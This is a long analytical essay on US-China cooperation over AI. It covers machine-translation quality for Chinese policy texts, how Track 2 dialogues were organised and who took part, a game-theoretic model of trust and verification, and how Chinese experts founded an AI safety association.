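The errors are more informative than the scores. The judges found nothing wrong with 41% of the translations by the largest Hy-MT3 model. They found at least one mistranslation in 32%, a terminology problem in 18%, and an omission or addition in 5.5%. The previous version had mistranslations in 56% of the texts and omissions or additions in 21%. It once translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "the summer rains". Omissions are the worst of these errors for a reader who doesn't know Chinese, because a fluent English paragraph gives no sign that a sentence is missing.

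Only one of these recent evaluations had people rate a translation of a Chinese political document. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* (He and Ghassemiazghandi, December 2025) reports how three experienced translators rated ChatGPT's English version of the Chinese government's 2023 work report on a six-point scale. ChatGPT averaged 5.5 for fluency and 5.2 for grammar but only 4.4 for cultural and ideological accuracy. The scores are weak evidence about late-2026 models because the detailed analysis covers three attempts at a single paragraph and the paper does not name the version of ChatGPT.

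The examples also raise a doubt about what the lowest score measures. He and Ghassemiazghandi fault ChatGPT for writing "the party" where the official English has "the Communist Party of China", and for "epidemic" or "pandemic" where it has "Covid-19". In both cases ChatGPT stayed closer to the Chinese words. The official version is easier for a newcomer to follow, but an analyst who wants to know what the Chinese text contains may prefer the literal one, especially in view of Mokry's findings. (The researchers' own prompt told ChatGPT that the party congress meets every ten years. It meets every five, and no amount of fluency in either language would catch that mistake.)

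High averages can also hide particular weaknesses. For the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues collected 3,456 items in 109 languages and accepted an item only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed on it while a human translation passed. One item is an English sentence about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre record. Leading models translated it into Czech using the feminine word for nurse. Because contributors looked for failures, the benchmark does not measure how often ordinary translations go wrong, but it suggests that models can miss something obvious to a person even in a sentence with no difficult words.

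Together, these tests are good evidence that software can do most of the work of translation, the second ability, provided that someone checks key terms and looks for missing passages. The ratings of political accuracy give only a little evidence about whether software can judge a text, and none of the tests cover speaking in a meeting.

### Judging meaning and authority

The word *anquan* (安全) illustrates the difference between translating a text and judging it. The work report that ChatGPT translated lists three requirements for 2022: contain the epidemic, stabilise the economy, and keep development *anquan*. The official English for the last is "ensuring security in development". "Safe development" is also defensible, but it might make an English reader think of industrial accidents.

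The choice matters more with AI, because a Chinese document about AI *anquan* might deal with hacking, leaks of personal data, forbidden political content, or AI systems that escape human control. In her commentary for CSIS, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies describes Chinese technical standards intended partly to stop chatbots from returning politically undesirable information. Calling such a document an "AI safety standard" may lead Western researchers to think that China is regulating loss of control, while always writing "AI security" may lead them to ignore a document that does address it. Neither translation is wrong, so a test of translation quality would not detect the problem. The reader has to check which measures the document requires, and a model can help if the reader knows to ask.

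How much authority a text carries is a separate question. The four texts that CSIS translated for that commentary were an official report of a meeting chaired by China's premier, remarks by a vice minister of science and technology, a CAICT white paper, and a journal article by a journalism professor and a master's student. In the article, the most confrontational of the four, the professor and student call AI leadership a tool of American hegemony and want China to organise regional groups to counter it. In English, all four texts look like Chinese views on AI, and a careless reader could mistake the student's view for the government's. Dismissing the article would also be a mistake, since Arcesati notes that such pessimism had become more common in China after Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips.

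Slogans also need explaining. Several of the texts refer to "high-quality" growth or development, an accurate translation that conveys almost nothing. According to Rogier Creemers of Leiden, it involves upgrading many of China's older industries instead of shedding them.

Researchers have begun to test whether models can interpret policy. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) has them find and interpret clauses in Chinese and English policies, propose solutions, and judge whether conduct complies. These tasks concern what a rule requires, but whether a ministry takes the rule seriously or a scholar's article reflects official thinking depends on facts outside the text.

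Foreigners who do read Chinese get this wrong as well, and sometimes in the opposite direction from official translators. Mokry found that Beijing's English tends to tone China's ambitions down. Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation* reports on a study of renderings that make Xi Jinping sound more warlike. The study's authors pointed out that in the speech concerned he was referring to ideological and systemic tensions with the West, and not to armed conflict. CSIS's *Translation Matters* traces some conclusions of a 2020 State Department paper on China to one particular translation of a Chinese phrase from 2013. The article recommends that experts routinely consult one another about the translation of important terms. In this case someone had already translated the phrase, and what the department lacked was a second reader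 to question the choice. (Whether a different translation would have changed American policy is another matter.)

### Machine sorting in Australian intelligence

The case for human readers looks strongest where there is far more text than they can read. According to a Lowy Institute column, the Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts foreign communications, uses AI for what it calls "the triage of large volumes of data to identify high value intelligence". The Directorate has also advertised several jobs for Mandarin speakers, who, according to the column, have to check what the software selects.

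Chinese state sources produce so much material that machine sorting is unavoidable, as the column accepts. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes some 15,000 articles a day in 11 languages. Skimming a single day's output at one article a minute would take 250 hours, the work of about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. China's foreign ministry also briefed journalists 230 times in 2024.

Sorting software may flag something trivial, which a Mandarin speaker will notice when she reads it. It may also discard something important, which nobody will notice unless she regularly reads a sample of what it rejected. Because a sample is enough, the number of checkers can grow much more slowly than the amount of text. But an agency with no checkers who speak Mandarin cannot estimate how much it is missing.

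The column's best example is a phrase, roughly "meet each other halfway", that Chinese diplomats used repeatedly when relations with Australia were frozen between 2020 and 2022. Read literally, it means that both sides should share the work of repairing relations. According to the column, China used it to blame Australia and demand that Australia change course. The literal translation is accurate, so better translation software would not help. The column asserts that AI sorting misses this meaning but reports no test, and a current model might explain the phrase correctly if an analyst asked. The column's other main evidence, Mokry's figure of 70%, is less persuasive because Mokry found that ordinary translation tools reveal nearly all of those differences.

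Australia's shortage also has causes that do not apply to most AI safety work. Fewer than 400 students without a Chinese family background took Chinese in their final year of school in 2015. Many Australians with Chinese or Taiwanese roots know the language, but security vetting treats continuing foreign ties as a risk, which makes it harder for them to get jobs that require clearance. A think tank that works from published documents can hire them, and one or two people may be enough to check what the machine selects.

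### Language inside a meeting

Meetings pose a different problem, because misunderstandings can go unnoticed even when everyone is trying to be clear. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the retired general Jack Shanahan describes unofficial talks he joined around 2020, where American and Chinese participants were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Americans took some time to realise that the Chinese defined such weapons differently and that the two sides were "talking past each other". For example, where an American would say "system", a Chinese participant might use a word that translates as "platform".

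Shanahan does not explain what followed from this mismatch, but it could matter. In English military usage, a platform is usually the vehicle, ship or aircraft that carries a weapon, while a weapon system can also include the sensors and the software that selects targets. A rule about platforms might therefore leave out the AI. Even if an interpreter correctly translated the word as "platform", both delegations could have left mistakenly believing that they agreed.

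The participants grasped the difference only when both sides wrote their definitions down. This took access, because neither side could have settled a joint definition alone. It also took language skill, mainly in comparing two texts and asking what each term includes rather than in conversation. Someone who knew Chinese military writing might have warned the Americans about the difference earlier. Machine translation could now help prepare such a comparison, but only the Chinese participants could confirm what they meant.

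Live interpreting can also go wrong. Sixth Tone's *When Diplomacy Is Lost in Translation* recounts an interview in which Mao Zedong told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger". Mao's propaganda minister, who was interpreting, used the more familiar word "scarecrow", which weakened the criticism. Mao noticed a problem only because Strong did not react, and he stopped to ask whether she had understood. Strong was relying on Mao's interpreter and could not have corrected him herself.

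Interpreters can also be too literal. At the US-China talks in Alaska in 2021, the Chinese interpreter faithfully reproduced official jargon, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China’s translated foreign affairs discourse*. In the article's older example, the Chinese government translated *xuanchuan* as "propaganda" when it meant publicity, until the English word's bad reputation became a problem.

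Tone is harder still. An American participant in Shanahan's talks was never sure whether a Chinese official who proposed a "75% safety level" was joking.

Many Chinese AI experts speak and read English, so a foreign delegation does not need many Mandarin speakers to talk with them. Duff expects that participants, at least those who follow technology, will already be quite familiar with Western ideas about advanced AI, so dialogues can move more quickly to concrete proposals.

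English is a poorer substitute for reading Chinese. Mokry observes that the Chinese government writes its Chinese statements for people at home and the English versions for foreigners, and an individual expert may do the same with a Chinese memo and an English talk. The people who speak English best may also not be the ones who draft the rules. And people speaking English together can fail to notice that they mean different things by a word such as "platform", because it sounds familiar to everyone.

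If a dialogue produces a joint text in both languages and only the Chinese participants can read both, the foreign participants have to trust that the versions match. Machine translation gives them a partial check, much as it did for Mokry. For the terms the agreement depends on, they would want at least one person on their side who can read both versions and is present while the wording can still change.

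## Access: who gets to meet Chinese officials and experts

Access is the ability to meet the relevant Chinese people or obtain the relevant Chinese material. Even someone who reads both languages can correct a joint text only if she is in the room. There are at least four kinds of access (to material, the country, experts and officials), and people often have one without the others.

### Four kinds of access

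Access to material is the easiest kind to get, because much of it is public. CSET's *Into the Minds of China's Military AI Experts* (2024) points to a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles that set out what Chinese defence experts claim about AI and warfare. A researcher can do this kind of work without an invitation if they have the journals and can read them.

Other material is unavailable even to people who know many of the right experts. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, takes part in the unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), she said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the Americans were "still waiting" for China to do the same. By then, the two teams had held eleven rounds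 of talks.

The World AI Conference in Shanghai is probably the simplest way to get access to the country. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the 2025 conference, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks, as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Visitors can learn things there that people would rarely admit in writing. For example, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that practitioners repeatedly described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

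Conference visitors may still learn little about what officials intend. The heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Asia Society that the government was not pressing them to stop letting anyone download their models. Meanwhile, press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. The laboratory heads may not have known about this or may not have wanted to discuss it with foreigners.

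Meeting Chinese experts does not require a visit to China. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams hold the in-person rounds of their dialogue in third countries and met online during the pandemic, so an American could have taken part for years without entering China.

Access to officials does not guarantee access to people who understand the technology. The Chinese delegation at the official Geneva talks in 2024 consisted of foreign policy experts. Asia Society also warns that bodies with authority over AI can lack the specialised capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. An organisation that says it lacks access might therefore need an introduction to a ministry or a laboratory, or it might only need a library, and these require very different resources.

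### How organisers set up a Track 2 dialogue

A Track 2 dialogue mainly provides regular access to experts, with some indirect access to officials. Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have described in some detail how it came about.

Organisers of a dialogue first need a Chinese host. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, recalls that in July 2019 her centre held a session on AI at an international forum and invited foreign specialists. Afterwards Brookings proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to the centre's head, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The first round took place that October. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name Fu and John Allen, a retired American general, as the initiators.

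Three months is quick, and the host was new. Tsinghua founded the centre only in November 2018, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Americans can't have chosen it for its record, so Fu's own position probably mattered more.

The series that met in Thailand in May 2024 seems to have begun differently. A participant told DefenseScoop that an expert proposed around 2018 that the series take up AI, which suggests the talks already existed. Adding a topic to existing talks is presumably easier than finding a new host.

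Dialogues also need funding. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) write in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, that the choice of funder can affect whether outsiders take the talks seriously. Their example is the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

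Organisers must then decide where to meet. Brookings and Tsinghua look for neutral countries, and held their ninth round in Munich in February 2024. Germany is an American ally, so "neutral" seems to mean only that the meeting is in neither side's country. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, and advise organisers to check visa rules, which kept some scientists away from Pugwash.

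Neutral ground is not essential, however. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a four-day meeting in Beijing with a Chinese co-host. The Americans may have found Beijing easier to accept because this was the dialogue's eighth round and its subject was less military.

Each side then needs a team. Xiao says her centre draws on a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts, who meet among themselves between rounds even if they do not attend every session. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, describes both teams as consistent over the years. Guest and colleagues see a trade-off, since newcomers create more relationships while repeated meetings create stronger ones.

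Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers use interpreters who know machine learning as well as both languages. Organisers could instead select participants who speak fluent English, but this may exclude good candidates. At the public event in January 2025, all three Chinese panellists spoke English.

Interpreters cannot settle what a technical term should mean, so the Brookings and Tsinghua teams formed a working group on terminology. They were encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of discussion. Xiao and Zhu report that the two teams agreed on 25 AI terms but still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Brookings describes the more modest aim, for the first six terms, of comparing definitions that each government's agencies had already published.

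The teams agreed to keep the talks private and published nothing about them for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, says these memos mattered because each country has a reason to cut corners on safety and deploy its own systems faster if it thinks the other does not understand the dangers. A memo on failures is evidence that the other side's experts understand the dangers, though it does not show that the army will listen to those experts.

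The teams also used invented scenarios to get past prepared statements. Schneider wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Later the teams played war games with Americans and Chinese on the same side. Sometimes the Chinese team wrote the scenarios, and the Americans learned from its choices which dangers it worried about. This would be hard to learn from published documents, because writers choose their subjects for many other reasons.

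An exercise in the Thailand series had a more definite result. Participants imagined that a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because its algorithm had made a mistake. They concluded that neither China nor the United States would believe the other's claim that such a death was an accident, unless the country responsible could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. An American participant told DefenseScoop that the exercise persuaded the Chinese to discuss details as well as broad principles. (A Chinese participant might remember this differently.)

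The group then drafted standards for testing military AI. These probably became the white paper that CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises, since both cover testing and how countries should investigate serious accidents. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts worked on the white paper for nearly two years and agreed on 22 practices.

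Finally, participants have to tell officials what they learned. Xiao and Zhu write that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. CISS already does commissioned research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. On the American side, the Thailand team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

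Some of the reporting is less formal. A former senior US official in the Thailand series said that people like him can debrief their old colleagues "over a beer", and that he hopes the same happens in China, though the Americans cannot see what their counterparts report. He also assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information on the Americans for Chinese intelligence, and he doesn't mind, because the Americans want their message to reach Beijing.

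### What qualified the American participants

The table gives the qualifications that public introductions and interviews mention for seven Americans who helped start or took part in these dialogues.

| Participant | Dialogue | Stated qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| John Allen | Brookings-Tsinghua, co-initiator | Retired general |
| Colin Kahl | Brookings-Tsinghua, head of the US team | Under secretary of defense for policy under Biden; Stanford professor |
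| Ryan Hass | Brookings-Tsinghua | Helped run Xi's 2015 state visit from inside the US government; directs Brookings' China centre |
| R. David Edelman | Brookings-Tsinghua | Former official; took part in a UN expert group on cybersecurity; directs a technology and security project at MIT |
| Chris Meserole | Brookings-Tsinghua, co-founder | Directed Brookings' AI initiative; now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies |
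| Jacquelyn Schneider | Brookings-Tsinghua | Directs war games at Hoover; studies cybersecurity and autonomous technology |
| Jack Shanahan | Thailand series | Retired Air Force lieutenant general; first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center |

At least five of the seven had served in government or the armed forces, several at a high level. Such experience helps in a dialogue because Chinese hosts have a reason to listen to a former under secretary, as do his successors in Washington. Meserole and Schneider were introduced through their subject knowledge, and Shanahan has both rank and knowledge of military AI.

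Rank can also give people something in common. Guest and colleagues cite a handbook on Track 2 diplomacy that suggests putting Indian and Pakistani submariners in a separate working group when the main group is stuck, because they share experience that the diplomats lack.

The introductions don't mention Mandarin, so we can't tell how many of the seven speak it. Organisers evidently think audiences want to hear about past office and subject knowledge, but a short introduction leaves out how someone's career began. A participant might have got her first government job because of her Chinese, and then been invited to the dialogue because of that job.

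These are also the people who appear in public. Less senior specialists may gain access another way. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, became directly involved in September 2023 through the working group on terminology. She is only one case, and on the Chinese side, but her example suggests that careful work on language can lead to access as well as substitute for it.

### The claim that Track 2 talks put AI on the 2023 agenda

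The strongest claim for this access is that it helped lead Biden and Xi to agree, at their November 2023 summit, to start official talks on AI. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven results without Track 2 dialogues. The participant argued that AI is complicated and that officials had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

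The explanation is plausible. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman says officials have little time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies and rely on outside experts for ideas. People who had spent four or five years discussing military AI with Chinese counterparts could have told a White House adviser which parts Beijing was willing to talk about.

But the participant had worked on these talks for years and acknowledged that critics doubted their value. Anonymity makes the claim harder to check, because readers cannot ask the participant which officials heard which advice. The interview also took place in May 2024, around the time of the first official meeting on AI, when credit for starting the official talks was probably worth more than it is now.

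The claim also lacks a comparison with what would have happened without Track 2. The presidents' advisers might well have proposed discussing AI anyway, because there were other reasons to do so by late 2023. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and Britain had held an international summit on AI safety two weeks before the presidents met. Dong recalls that AI was already a buzzword in discussions of international security by September 2023.

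Dozens of unofficial dialogues between the two countries cover subjects other than AI. One could test whether the AI dialogues put AI on the summit's agenda by counting how many of those other subjects also reached the summit, and how many of the summit's seven results had no such dialogue behind them. A dated memo from a Track 2 participant to an official who worked on the agenda would also help. Without such evidence, it seems more likely that the dialogues affected how well prepared officials were than that they determined whether AI came up at all.

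Edelman doubts that Track 2 talks can provide more access than Track 1, but he hopes they contribute better ideas than officials would otherwise have. His doubt deserves some weight because he takes part in such a dialogue and has no obvious reason to play down its access.

If he is right, the value of unofficial access depends on whether the governments are talking. The two governments held no round of their AI dialogue between the Geneva meeting in 2024 and their May 2026 agreement to resume talks, although their presidents endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions in November 2024. During that gap, an American with good Chinese contacts could offer officials access that was scarce. When official talks resume, one more contact is less useful than before, while a well-prepared proposal may become more useful. A Chinese-language analyst could help write such a proposal without having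 met any Chinese officials or experts, although she would have to guess which parts the Chinese side would reject.

### Too few technical experts

Some critics think the dialogues have enough contacts but involve the wrong people. Xu and Sun (2024) observe in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or company representatives. They worry that such groups focus on geopolitics and neglect the technical side of AI safety. They think scientists could identify problems that diplomats would miss and would find it easier to keep politics out of the discussion. Sun is himself a fellow at CISS, one of the main host institutions, so the criticism comes from an insider.

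The shortage varies between dialogues. Computer scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and CNAS lists participants with computer science and corporate backgrounds in the talks behind the white paper on testing. CISS's dialogue with European experts, which met four times in 2024 and 2025, included technology companies. There are also more dialogues on AI safety now than when Xu and Sun wrote. But in September 2026 Kimmel found that much of the key expertise in both countries was outside policy circles, in AI companies, universities and safety organisations. He recommends that Washington invite public comments before official talks, as it did for a new US-China trade board.

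This gap is partly a problem of access, even though another translator or retired ambassador would not fill it. Engineers at leading AI companies usually need their employers' permission to attend. Guest and colleagues warn that institutions may refuse if they think their staff will reveal how to build more powerful systems. The people who know most about the technology therefore work for the employers with the most to lose from a careless remark.

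Guest and colleagues advise organisers of dialogues on catastrophic AI risks to invite mainly people with a technical background. They say all participants should have good connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence, be willing to look beyond official positions, and follow the rules of the meeting. Participants should also understand how little influence some of their counterparts have, or they may feel deceived if a Chinese professor agrees with them and his university then does the opposite.

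The guide also suggests inviting people from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. This can backfire because nearly all the other leading countries in AI research are American allies, so the Chinese participants could be outnumbered. Organizers could also publish only some of the participants' names, since being known to have met Chinese counterparts can harm a career at home. This advice comes mostly from a 1975 conference on genetic engineering, the Pugwash conferences, a series of workshops on AI ethics, and handbooks on resolving violent conflicts. The guide acknowledges that its writers had limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

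Choosing topics carefully can make it safer for technical people to attend dialogues. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn that a participant might explain how to build a more dangerous system or reveal how advanced her country's or company's systems already are. They list low-risk subjects, such as lessons from testing models before release, "red lines" that developers should not cross, and methods for detecting abnormal behavior in AI systems. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, from Oxford, proposes leaving tests for dangerous capabilities to official talks and having Track 2 groups discuss new approaches to safety.

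Kimmel polled seven former officials and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work. The topics they rated highest on feasibility and value together were AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The ranking is uncertain because the group was small and Kimmel found everyone through his own contacts and referrals. But a useful discussion of biosecurity controls would clearly need biologists and people who test models.

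The guide from Guest and colleagues also recommends that dialogues avoid dwelling on military uses of AI, because national security encourages people to see one side's gain as the other's loss. Yet both the Brookings-Tsinghua and the Thailand dialogues have concentrated on military AI. Their organisers reduced the problem by discussing accidents that neither army would want. This military focus also helps explain who attends. Retired generals and defence officials are the obvious people to invite to talks about autonomous weapons, but they may be less suited to discussing how to test a chatbot for knowledge of pathogens.

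## Trust, credibility and standing

Standing is a position, such as past office or scientific rank, that gives others a reason to listen. Credibility is the likelihood that they will believe what they hear. Trust is the expectation that the other side will not exploit one's cooperation. A retired general may have enough standing to get into a meeting, but the Chinese participants may not believe him. Even if they do, their government may still refuse to risk anything on his country's promises. The first problem is a lack of credibility and the second is a lack of trust, though people tend to call both a lack of "trust".

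The general may have standing without trust. His hosts want to hear from someone who ran a Pentagon office, but they may also assume that he will report everything they say. A translator may be trusted but lack standing. Both delegations might show her confidential drafts because she has never leaked one, but no vice minister would change his schedule to hear her opinion of autonomous weapons.

People can find a claim credible without trusting whoever makes it, if they can check it. AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution, tested Chinese and foreign models for severe risks using software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Foreign experts who know the software can judge the laboratory's methods whatever they think of its motives. Conversely, someone can trust an old friend and still doubt his forecast of what his ministry will do, if the friend is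 too junior to know.

### Trust between people, organisations and states

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as "encapsulated interest". On his account, an American researcher trusts a Chinese colleague if she thinks he will treat her interests as part of his own because he wants their relationship to continue. Such trust covers particular matters, so she may trust him to keep her remarks confidential but not to tell her about Chinese military plans.

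Hardin's account of trust fits people who meet every year. According to Brookings, David Edelman of the Brookings team and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua shared a stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026. If either misrepresented the other in public, both would lose a counterpart they had spent years getting to know.

Organisations can build similar relationships, but governments can easily damage them. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* reports that in March 2026 several Chinese scientific societies boycotted a leading AI conference after its organisers cited a US sanctions list in barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. In March 2025, the US government also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfer. AI Frontiers notes that the listing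 does not forbid non-commercial contact, but expects it to discourage such contact because the limits on technical subjects are unclear.

Hardin's idea works less well between states, because governments change and officials on one side know little about what motivates officials on the other. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) uses a less demanding concept, in which a state trusts another if it believes the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. Trust in this sense doesn't require friendship. The concept also explains how two states that would both honour an agreement can fail to make one, since each may fear that the other would cheat.

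Trust between individuals does not automatically extend to their governments. Xiao may be sure that Edelman is honest with her, but she has no reason to think that the US government will consult him before it sanctions another Chinese laboratory.

### How much trust cooperation needs

Game theorists represent Kydd's problem as an assurance game. Suppose two governments each decide whether to hold back a dangerous type of AI system until they have tested it. Each receives R if both hold back and P if neither does. If only one holds back, it receives S and the other receives T. In an assurance game R is greater than T, so each government would rather cooperate than exploit the other's restraint, and hesitates only because the other might not cooperate.

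Let p be the chance that the other side cooperates. Cooperating then gives an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and defecting gives pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperation pays if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

which rearranges to

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

and therefore to

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Compared with defecting, a government loses P − S by cooperating with a defector and gains R − T by cooperating with a cooperator. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −3, it risks losing 4 to gain 1, so it should cooperate only if p, the probability that the other government cooperates, is above 0.8.

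Verification can reduce the trust required. If inspectors or technical monitoring detect cheating early, the cooperating government can respond before it falls far behind. If this raises S from −3 to 0, the possible loss shrinks to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.5. The table shows other changes with similar effects.

| Change | R | T | P | S | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 4 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.8 |
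| Verification limits the loss from being exploited | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalties reduce the gain from exploiting | 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Cooperation becomes more valuable | 7 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Mutual defection becomes more dangerous | 4 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Verification and penalties together | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the structure is useful for the dispute about language and trust. A government that learns an unrestrained race is more dangerous than it thought needs less trust to cooperate, even if its opinion of the other side has not changed. Good evidence about AI risks can therefore partly substitute for trust, and translated papers can convey that evidence.

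In the model, trust does not matter if a government would gain more by exploiting the other than by cooperating. If T is 5 while R is still 4, for example, that government does better to defect at every value of p. Much of the disagreement over China is about whether either government has payoffs like these. Someone who thinks Beijing would always take a lead if offered one will not be persuaded by the argument that Americans should get to know their Chinese counterparts.

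Credibility matters because it affects p. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that an American safety proposal is sincere. A speech about the dangers of AI will not change their minds if an insincere government would make the same speech. Kydd therefore emphasises costly signals, which a trustworthy state is much more willing to send than an untrustworthy one. If a sincere American government would be the first to accept strict limits on its own companies with probability 0.9, and an insincere one with probability 0.2, then its doing so should raise the officials' estimate from 0.5 to about 0.82, which would be just enough under the starting payoffs. Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose arms reductions and troop withdrawals in the late 1980s persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

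### Interest without trust

Edelman says the seven-year dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has taken place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both governments fear that AI could lead them into an accidental war, or that terrorists or criminals could use it for biological or cyber attacks. His colleague Ryan Hass says progress has been "very jagged", and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. Hass calls the official Geneva meeting of 2024 "shambolic" but blames poor diplomatic preparation and mismatched expectations, which better staff work could have corrected without any increase in trust.

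The assurance game helps explain how the private dialogue survived. A government risks little when its academics attend a Track 2 meeting. Edelman points out that governments have "total deniability", so they can ignore or disown whatever the participants suggest. Suppose that attending is worth 0.5 more than staying away if the partner cooperates, and 0.1 less if it doesn't, because of wasted time and leaked information. Attending is then the better choice whenever p, the probability that the partner cooperates, exceeds about 0.17.

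Seven years of talks are therefore good evidence that shared interest can keep people talking, but much weaker evidence that it could sustain limits on training powerful models, where a government that held back alone might lose a great deal. Edelman was also describing governments, whereas he and Xiao have probably developed some trust in Hardin's sense, which may be why the participants can say anything useful to one another.

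Chinese participants seem to hope that talks will produce trust, without requiring it beforehand. In CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), Xiao and three Chinese guests discussed the role of Track 2 talks under "insufficient mutual trust", including whether dialogue makes policy more predictable. Predictability is a modest aim, but it improves the estimate of p.

The model can also represent RAND's opposing argument that relationships built early make later cooperation possible. Suppose two governments have a working relationship worth 2 to each, which ends if either defects. Subtracting 2 from T, P and S leaves the possible loss at 4 but raises the gain from cooperating with a cooperator from 1 to 3, so the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.57. RAND thinks a shallow relationship can be enough, and suggests that even meetings that repeat points of agreement may be useful.

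RAND's nuclear precedent is ambiguous because RAND reports more than one reason why the United States did not share the safety devices with Pakistan. The experts lacked contact with each other, but American policymakers also feared that the devices would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher level of readiness. That fear might have stopped the transfer even if the experts had known each other well.

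RAND sees a similar danger in AI. A test that measures whether a model can help with cyber attacks could also help train a model to carry them out. Human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots behave well, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. RAND therefore recommends that the two countries discuss less technical matters, such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so the Americans might have something to learn. Keeping to less technical matters limits what the United States would lose if its trust proved mistaken, so RAND's plan needs less trust than its argument for relationships might suggest.

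Interests and relationships can reinforce each other. A shared fear of accidents can lead two teams to meet, and repeated meetings then give each team a reason to keep the other's goodwill. That goodwill would matter most in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control.

### How Chinese insiders built a safety association

The people with the most standing in Beijing are Chinese. Academics there often carry policy ideas to the leadership, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie paper that draws on dozens of interviews. They describe how a small group of well-connected experts created the China AI Safety and Development Association, and the founders' standing came from different sources:

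- Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, knows diplomacy and became the association's public champion.
- Andrew Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control.
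- Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the UN Security Council.

A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In 2023 several prominent ones signed international statements, and China attended the British summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. These institutes gave the Chinese experts a model to adapt and a practical argument for a Chinese counterpart, since China had no obvious body to send to meetings with them.

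The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced publicly at a BAAI conference in June 2024, where comments by Max Tegmark, a US-based AI researcher, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak enthusiastically about it. A month later, Communist Party leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. They did not specify which risks they meant or mention an institute, but some people took the decision as encouragement.

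Several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some claimed on their websites to represent a national institute. In September, Zeng showed a UN audience a slide that named a Chinese network similar to the foreign institutes, but months passed without an official announcement. The association appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Its founders had made it a coalition of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

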